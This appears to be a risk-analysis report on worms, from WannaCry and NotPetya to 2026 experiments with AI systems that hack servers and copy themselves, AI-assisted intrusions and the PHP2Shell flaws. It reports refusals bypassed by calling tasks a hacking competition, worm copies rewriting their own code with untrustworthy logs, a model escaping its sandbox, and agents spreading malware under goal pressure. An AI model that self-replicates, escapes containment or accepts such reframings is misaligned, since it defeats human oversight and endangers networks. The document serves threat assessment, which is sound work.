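The two big worms of 2017 attacked data, which takes longer to repair than congestion. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it that April.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected some 230,000 machines in about seven hours. Before encrypting anything, each copy checked whether a gibberish web address led to a live page, and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee, which halted most of the damage. Encryption continued at a slower rate because some firewalls and internet providers had blocked the address, apparently as a suspected threat, so copies behind them could not reach the page.

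WannaCry's most prominent victim was the National Health Service in England. In Spain, the worm got into office computers at Telefónica, the country's largest phone company, but the company said its customers' services were unaffected. WannaCry was apparently North Korean, and its payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because the attackers couldn't tell which victims had paid.

NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Russia aimed it at Ukraine. The worm arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used, and then spread inside each network using EternalBlue and passwords it found on infected machines. The passwords let it take over even machines that were patched against EternalBlue. NotPetya made whole disks unreadable, including the operating system.

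A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the worm hit more than 22 Ukrainian banks and two airports, and people had trouble withdrawing cash and paying by card. Of the cases here, it comes closest to a worm that disables banks and transport together.

The damage outside Ukraine was mostly unintended. NotPetya entered the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. It could rebuild its directory of users and machines only because a power cut had taken one copy, in Ghana, offline.

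### What the damage cost

Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion and NotPetya $10 billion, which may make them the most expensive cyberattacks so far.

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya is the better founded. It draws on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They compared those companies' customers with similar firms that weren't customers, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion, or 80% of the combined total. That total could be too high, because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections were. Another method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion.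 None of the eight companies was a bank, a passenger airline or a phone company, so the $10 billion figure is a poor guide to what a worm would cost those sectors.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost around $1 billion, which they got by scaling up the cost to English hospitals, about £6 million. They have little confidence in this estimate. Their upper limit is $4 billion, which assumes that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's, about $17,000.

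Much larger figures circulate for older worms, such as $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, two email worms from 2003 and 2004. Halstead and Righetti think these figures are far too high, and their case is convincing. Nobody has published the calculations behind them. Estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion in a single congressional hearing. Many of the biggest numbers came from a security firm called mi2g, which critics said had a commercial interest in alarming people. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of US organisations found a 1.6-fold rise over the same period. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

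### Why hobbyist worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti also use a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, and only four have appeared since. Individuals with modest skills seem to have written many of the early ones. Some wanted to show off or cause havoc, but the motive is unknown for about 30% of the worms on the list. The list depends on the same doubtful damage figures, since it includes only worms that somebody has claimed cost more than $800 million. But the decline is probably real, because the infection counts come from elsewhere and there is no obvious reason why exaggeration would have stopped in 2005.

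The main reason is that worms became harder to write. Nine of the 13 early worms spread mainly by email, and from 2003 Microsoft began building filters that soon caught over 90% of unwanted mail. That year it also started releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. One study of malware code estimates that ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected some 50 million computers in 2000, took one person two weeks to write. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at the skill level of a state agency.

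Professional criminals could still have built worms, but they had less reason to. A worm that infects every machine it can attracts police from many countries, as Conficker's owners discovered, and may hit victims in the country that shelters its author. Negotiating a ransom with one rich company is also easier than negotiating with 200,000 victims. North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack, over 300 times what WannaCry brought in.

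The Shadow Brokers leak was a kind of natural experiment, because it suddenly gave everyone access to exploits that only a few states could make. Two major worms followed within about two months, after eight years in which Johansmeyer's list has none. This supports the idea that exploits are the scarce part of a worm. But both worms came from states. Hobbyists could download the same exploits, yet none produced a major worm, even though there are many hobbyists and some would surely have liked to. Perhaps they ran out of time, since Halstead and Righetti estimate that patching would have closed the opportunity within about three months. Or perhaps the rest of the work was too hard for them, in which case an AI that only wrote exploits would help them less than the leak seems to imply.

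### Gaps in the record

These cases are too selective a sample to calculate the probability that a worm will disrupt a bank. People remember the spectacular worms, while those that fizzled left little trace. Even Johansmeyer's list omits Morris, Blaster, Welchia and Mirai. According to GAO, the director of the CERT centres estimated that as many as 80% of security incidents went unreported. Banks also have obvious reasons to keep quiet.

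A future worm could do more harm than these did. Slammer had no payload, WannaCry had a kill switch, and NotPetya's creators aimed it at one country. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer would probably have been far worse if it had carried a destructive payload or exploited a more widespread flaw. But most of the outages at banks and airlines date from 2003, when few computers installed updates automatically, and Slammer would do very little if released today.

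Still, Slammer shows that a worm can disrupt banks and airlines. It stopped cash machines and delayed flights by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and its author probably didn't intend to do either. But none of these worms is known to have halted a country's payments, flights or phone calls for weeks.

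## Laboratory tests of AI systems that break into servers and copy themselves

No recorded worm could work out a new way into a machine. In 2026 several research teams tested AI systems that choose their own methods. In two of the experiments, the AI both broke into machines and installed copies of itself on them, which is close to the scenario this report considers.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues released their prototype into a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. The network included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and devices such as a camera and a printer. The prototype ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were documented software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were mistakes that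 real companies often make, such as leaving a default password in place.

The worm started on a machine it already controlled inside the network, so the experiment tested spread but not entry from the internet. It looked for other machines, identified the software each one ran, and tried to exploit a weakness. Once it had administrator control of a machine, it installed a copy of itself, and the copy began looking for its own targets. The copies shared the passwords they found.

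On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The paper reports 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The copies kept copying themselves for about five generations on average, and for seven in two of the runs.

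Most individual attacks failed. The worm gained administrator control in 44% of its attempts and installed a working copy in 88% of those cases, so about 39% of attacks produced a new copy. Jack Clark, in Import AI (2026), calculates about 37% from slightly different averages. The worm made up for failures by trying again, often from a different machine and with a different approach.

In 66% of the failed break-ins, the worm had found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique, but wrote faulty code or misused a tool. Better models are likely to make fewer of these mistakes. In another 25%, it was looking for the right kind of flaw but did not find its exact location. The worm succeeded 63% of the time against flaws in network services, but only 34% to 49% of the time against web applications, which are among the systems that organisations most often have to expose to the internet.

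Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained administrator control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. Each of the 15 runs included three such machines, so the worm probably got into 41 of a possible 45, which shows how much retrying helps. This result is worrying because most organisations patch slowly.

But the researchers gave the worm a reference library that included published instructions for exploiting two of the three flaws. Those two flaws are also usable only by an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The third, in a programming tool called Marimo, can be exploited over the network without existing access, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts to exploit it.

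The model was fairly weak. It fits on one graphics chip, and earlier evaluations had judged that models of that size posed no great threat. Guan and colleagues attribute their results to the software they built around it, which supplied technical information and recorded what the worm had already tried. The copying step relied especially heavily on this software. The model kept making errors when it had to install the worm unaided, so the team wrote tools to do most of the job. The 88% success rate therefore depended heavily on human engineering, although an attacker would need to do that work only once.

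On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attack or a failed attempt to copy itself, though nobody had told it to. The researchers had placed the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them, and they checked infections directly because they could not trust the worm's logs.

### Where the worm's model ran

The Toronto worm is designed to sustain itself by running its model on captured machines, but the 15 main runs did not test this. The team had 30 graphics chips, too few to equip every copy of the test network, so all the runs shared them. Five machines in each network were treated as if they had strong chips. When the worm captured one of these, it launched extra copies of itself but kept using the shared chips.

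The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with real chips. They gave the worm the administrator passwords so it did not have to break in. The worm installed its model and got a copy of itself running on that model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). When the copy could use a model running elsewhere, 30 of the 32 attempts succeeded.

The evidence for a self-sustaining worm therefore comes from two experiments, each covering part of the process. If the success rates carry over, about 30% of attacks on a machine with a suitable chip would end with the worm running its own model there (44% of 69%). That could be enough to sustain a worm that often finds such machines.

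It is unclear how often the model would find servers that could run it. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics chips in four years, and that most of them could run the model. But Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have a suitable chip. They think the main obstacle to self-copying models outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such a chip.

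### Palisade's self-copying models

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an AI could break into a server and install a model on it in a single run. Each target was a web application with one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, running on a server with powerful chips. The AI had to break into the application, find the server's login details, copy a model onto the server and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a query.

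The team built four applications, each with a different common type of flaw. The first had a faulty check on a hash, a scrambled value of the kind websites store in place of passwords. The second ran text that it should only have displayed (template injection). The third passed visitors' input to its database as commands (SQL injection), and the fourth failed to check properly who was allowed to see which pages (broken access control). The results below are for the first application.

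| Model | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Runs in which it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
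| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

Only the Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can break into a server and install a model, but the model it installs is the weaker Qwen.

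The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came almost entirely from the models getting better at moving very large files onto an unfamiliar machine and getting a model running there. Their success at hacking barely changed. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The skills that improved are ordinary system administration, which AI companies have strong reasons to keep improving in their models.

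Refusals don't offer much protection. Qwen3.5-122B often refused, citing a lack of authorisation, but describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get it to comply. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

The team then tested whether a copy could carry on the attack. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. However, the researchers had arranged the route in advance, and every server on it had a suitable chip. Chains are also likely to fail. If each hop had the 33% success rate in the table, three in a row would succeed about one time in 28. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, success fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second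 and 6% on the third.

Palisade also published a simulator of how the models would spread if they performed as well in the real world as in the tests. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers call this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets.

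The figure also seems to be based on the assumption that every copy replicates as successfully as Opus. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the paper. At 45 minutes per attempt, there is time for 16 rounds in twelve hours, and an 81% success rate in every round would produce about 13,000 copies. But Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time, and at that rate 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. A moderate improvement in open-weight models could therefore greatly increase the number of copies.

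### Would an AI start a worm by itself?

In both experiments, people told the AI to spread. An AI system might instead start copying itself without being told to, with no human attacker involved. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw no model try this in its evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60%.

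Other researchers have seen such attempts in tests that created the conditions for them. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a cluster of machines. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents with conflicting tasks deployed self-replicating malware. So an AI might begin to spread while pursuing some other goal. Deliberate release by a person still looks simpler, since it requires only an instruction.

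### Breaking into 300 servers

Palisade's researchers wrote the target applications themselves. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai instead used real software to test whether 19 models could break into 300 servers. They did not test whether the models could copy themselves or move on to other machines.

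Each server ran one program with a known flaw, alongside one or three others without known flaws. The models received only the server's address and some standard security tools. They had three attempts at each server, with about 40 minutes or 40 steps per attempt. A server counted as broken into if any attempt succeeded.

Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to Gemini, and Kimi K2 Thinking, the best of the open-weight models, got into about half the servers. Scores on a general test of ability correlated strongly with success at breaking in (0.83 to 0.89). This suggests that models get better at breaking in as their general ability improves, even if nobody trains them for it. Adding secure programs to a server made little difference.

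The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers that differ in their other programs, so a 70% success rate means success on roughly 21 of the 30 flaws. The flaws date from 2015 to 2025, and all let an attacker run programs remotely.

The tools also included Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw published after its training had ended, a kind that Luo and colleagues describe as unknown from the model's point of view. But Metasploit already contained the exploit, so Gemini only had to recognise the program and pick the right exploit. This skill would be useful to an AI-steered worm, which has to match methods to machines, but the result is not much evidence that the models could write exploits themselves.

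### Are the laboratories too easy?

Critics of these experiments mostly accept the results but doubt that they would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thought that even a medium level of monitoring might make the outcome far less frightening. He also said that sending a 100-gigabyte model through a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* says the Toronto worm would probably have been easy to detect too, because it was slow and made little effort to hide.

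Guan and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their network as a worst case, and say in their published answers to questions that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They deliberately left out concealment to make their work less useful to criminals, but a real attacker would have no such reason to omit it. They also argue that their central finding still holds, that an AI can devise its own attacks, copy itself and use stolen computing power.

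That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it doesn't settle how fast a worm would spread. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, and it spent as long on each of the other nine as on a vulnerable one, it would spread about ten times more slowly than it did in Toronto. Defenders who had to remove infected machines within about two days on average could then take two or three weeks. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. That is far too slow to stop a worm spreading at the Toronto pace, but it might be fast enough to make one die out at a tenth of that pace.

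Palisade has a better answer to the objection about file size. A self-copying model can only run on servers with powerful chips, and the owners of such servers routinely move large models. In some runs, the AI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, instead of copying it from the previous machine, although nobody had suggested this. Such a download could easily look like normal work. O'Reilly's objection is stronger for a bank's payment network, where a sudden transfer of 100 gigabytes would be odd. But a worm like the Toronto one would not need to send the model there, because copies on ordinary machines can query a model running elsewhere.

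In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, another Fudan team (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on networks with some defences. The team built eight imitation company networks, known as cyber ranges, with 156 machines in total, of which 113 were decoys that were not on the intended route through the network. Some of the networks had antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services that alert defenders when somebody interacts with them. In a few, another AI agent acted as the defender and reacted to suspicious activity.

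The AI systems started with access to one entry point and had two hours to take over as much of the network as they could. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average. The other five systems averaged between 6% and 15%. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which weaknesses to look for, its score rose to 46.3%.

The failures support the critics. The systems wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness, which could hardly have happened in the Toronto test because every machine there had one. They often failed to search a captured machine for passwords that would have opened the next one. They also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, so an alert security team would have had a good chance of noticing them.

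The antivirus software was less of an obstacle. When the software deleted a malicious file, the AI could rewrite the file and quickly regain access. An AI-steered worm could get past content filtering in much the same way.

Results also varied a great deal between runs. In one attempt on a vulnerable messaging server, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit and failed, while in another it wrote its own and got in. Such inconsistency would be a serious drawback for someone using an AI to break into one particular company. It is less of a problem for a worm, because its copies can keep trying and it doesn't need to infect any particular machine.

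The UK AI Security Institute has a comparable test, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, but other researchers cannot run it. In at least one test on a live company network, cited by Guan and colleagues, an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers. ARTEMIS used large commercial models and did not copy itself, so the result is evidence about break-ins on real networks but not about worms.

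The critics' case has also weakened because the models in these experiments are now old. The Toronto team used an open-weight model from 2025. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6, Palisade's best performer, and Opus 4.7, which Liu and colleagues tested. Its current models include Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2, and Google from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4. Today's best models could probably achieve much higher success rates than those above.

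A self-copying worm would need an open-weight model, and the best of those are some months behind the commercial ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so an open-weight model with similar abilities may well exist by now. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports supporting evidence from Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process, although Anthropic had simplified the tests by removing some security steps.

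### AI that finds unknown flaws

The worms in these experiments relied on well-understood flaws and mistakes. Guan and colleagues argue that these are enough for a worm to spread, because most real attacks rely on them too, and that the public debate has paid too much attention to zero-days. But exploits for new flaws are the scarce part of an AI-built worm, and an AI that finds such flaws and writes the exploits could supply them.

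The debate grew rapidly in April 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Liu and colleagues cite Mythos as an example of a system that can search large codebases and write working exploits for difficult flaws in real software. The Decoder reports that models like it were finding thousands of serious zero-days. In one test, Mythos broke out of the closed environment Anthropic was running it in, gained access to the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Air and colleagues note that it did not copy its weights anywhere.

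Later tests by other researchers make hype a poor explanation for Anthropic's announcement, although Futurism called it fearmongering and hype, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models sound powerful. Liu and colleagues gave six publicly available systems the addresses of 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws: 18 zero-days, 56 that were already public and 36 that the researchers had planted. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws in an average run, and 31 of the 110 at least once in three runs. The systems also found flaws that the researchers had not known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that let an attacker write files onto the server.

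GPT-5.5 mostly failed because it did not explore the applications thoroughly. It found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. When the researchers told it which pages had flaws and what kind, its success rate doubled to 33%.

AI systems do much better when somebody has already found the flaw. In August 2026 a Fudan system called Whitzard reproduced 91.2% of the flaws in CyberGym, a standard test based on real software, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). Reproducing a flaw means triggering it, and using it to take control of a machine can take a lot more work. But reproducing the flaw is a large part of the job for an attacker who reads about a new one and wants to exploit it before everyone has patched.

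A low success rate matters much less when an attacker uses AI to find an exploit for an ordinary worm than when AI steers the worm itself. Each failed attack by an AI-steered worm loses time and might alert somebody. An attacker looking for an exploit can run the AI a thousand times in private, discard the failures and test the one success on their own machines. The finished worm needs no graphics chips or large files, so O'Reilly's objection about noise does not apply to it. The attacker also doesn't need an open-weight model and could use a commercial one if they can get past its safeguards.

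The main uncertainty is whether AI systems are finding flaws that allow an elite exploit, as Halstead and Righetti define it. ComfyUI, for example, is unlikely to run on many banks' or airlines' exposed servers. Defenders can also use the same models to find and patch such flaws first. Even thousands of serious zero-days might include only a few of these flaws, although the Slammer worm needed only one.

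## AI in attacks on live systems since 2025

Attackers have used AI to break into real organisations since at least 2025, and by autumn 2026 several governments were warning about it. In the documented cases, people chose the targets, and the AI mostly worked from computers the attackers already controlled rather than from newly infected machines, as a worm would.

### Break-ins carried out by AI

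The best-known case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

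*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this espionage group with others that Anthropic had caught, using data on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The group used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but dozens of less dangerous attackers used at least as many. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the AI go from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

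Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop malware or other tools, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to another inside a network, as a worm must do constantly. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample was not random.

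Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Five of them show how far attackers had got:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known results | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Stole mail from at least eight | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
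| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 | Took data from an education company and a government agency, and got into a retailer's systems | Searched for unknown flaws, wrote exploits, explored networks |
| Affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters | No total given | Several large data thefts | Tested stolen credentials, explored networks, copied out data |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Got inside at least 14 | Helped write an exploit, managed other AI agents, built a search engine for stolen data |
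| Russian-speaking group attacking AI companies | About 30 in four days | Stole keys from at least one vendor; no total given | Adapted one attack to each company |

People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and decided how to make money from it. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more independence for the AI did not always mean more damage. The main change was that one person could do more. The hacktivist worked alone, and a ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

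Attackers can also reach many victims without a worm. ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, without having to break into each customer separately as a worm would have.

The group that attacked AI companies came closer to what an AI-steered worm would do. It found a method that worked and tried it on about 30 companies, with small changes for each. But all the attacks came from the group's own infrastructure, so defenders could have stopped them by shutting it down.

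Several attackers also stole API keys, the credentials that give a company paid access to an AI model, and used them to run further attacks. One key worked for about three weeks, and the hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. An AI-steered worm could use stolen keys to get around the shortage of servers with powerful chips, because keys can be found on ordinary machines. Until the AI provider notices the misuse, the traffic seems to come from a paying customer.

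Anthropic concludes that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. That is true of the general methods, but some of the flaws were new. The hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on at least four sites. The Changsha group's AI produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. If most of those are real, a small group can now get a steady supply of zero-days, which have been the scarcest part of a worm.

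### The warnings of autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in its annual report that AI was making attacks easier, faster and cheaper. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service.

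On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated security-testing tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools searched for and attacked exposed services, and that some services went down and some systems were breached.

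The attackers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions weak passwords and badly protected interfaces between programs. It says the attackers didn't exploit new memory flaws or known flaws that owners had failed to patch. The Toronto worm relied partly on the same kinds of mistake, so these attacks support Guan and colleagues' argument that an AI-steered worm wouldn't need zero-days.

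According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is more reassuring for a well-run bank than for the internet as a whole, where weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October would have had about eight times as many reports as a spring month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It also excludes the rush of attacks on PHP described below, which began later in the month.

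The FBI had also warned that attackers were using AI testing tools at unprecedented speed. On 5 December it added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). As reported, these warnings describe attackers who can search for victims much faster than before, but not a worm.

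### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, AI-discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, provided something close to a natural test of whether such flaws would lead to a worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that PHP is used by 69.7% of the websites whose server-side language is known.

In August, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find two critical flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell. A person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warned that every installation answering web requests was at risk.

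News of the flaws spread before PHP released emergency patches on 21 October. The timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* begins on 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums. Later that day Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, so at least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before they appeared on forums.

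In The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*, the head of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by late that evening. The attack was less dangerous than these numbers suggest. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and senders labelled about a third of the traffic as defensive checking. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the exploits in circulation were AI-generated by people who didn't know enough to make them work.

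Much of the immediate disruption came from precautions. The NCSC advised organisations that could not patch to take their systems offline, and London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so. A large Japanese bank suspended some online services. The Australian government's cybersecurity site, which carried the official advice, also went offline. A frightening flaw can therefore cause outages without any successful attacks.

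Successful attacks took longer to appear. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported on 22 October that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* then described successful attacks on decoy servers that their owner had deliberately made easy to exploit. On 26 October, CISA added the PHP flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reported none.

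The most serious confirmed attacks targeted firewalls, because some firewalls use PHP for their administration pages. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that an attacker took full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in four countries by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream, the security company that discovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

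The attacker entered the US organisation's network through its firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* says the attacker then obtained a password from the firewall's management server and used it to explore the network's directory of users. Losing control of a firewall can undo much of the benefit of segmentation.

Attacks continued in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes campaigns against Check Point security gateways dating back to 30 October. Some used destructive tools against servers that run companies' virtual machines. Still, about three weeks after the patches, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins after millions of attempts.

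### Why no PHP worm followed

Fast patching does not explain the lack of a worm. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 50 million exposed servers, and that over half were still unpatched on 19 November. That would leave at least 25 million unpatched servers, more than 300 times as many as Slammer infected. VirusTotal found far fewer, just over five million internet addresses running PHP, perhaps because it counted differently, but even that would be plenty for a worm.

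Many owners had no official patch to install. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The security company Wiz found that the number of vulnerable exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine.

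A better explanation is that the exploit rarely carries over from one server to the next. The attacker has to know how PHP has arranged its data in the server's memory, which depends on the exact version, the add-ons and the website's own software. This is hard to find out remotely because a wrong guess usually crashes the process. Modern systems also randomise memory addresses, and TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* lists this defence as a likely reason for the small number of breaches. Slammer did not have this problem because the same packet worked on tens of thousands of machines.

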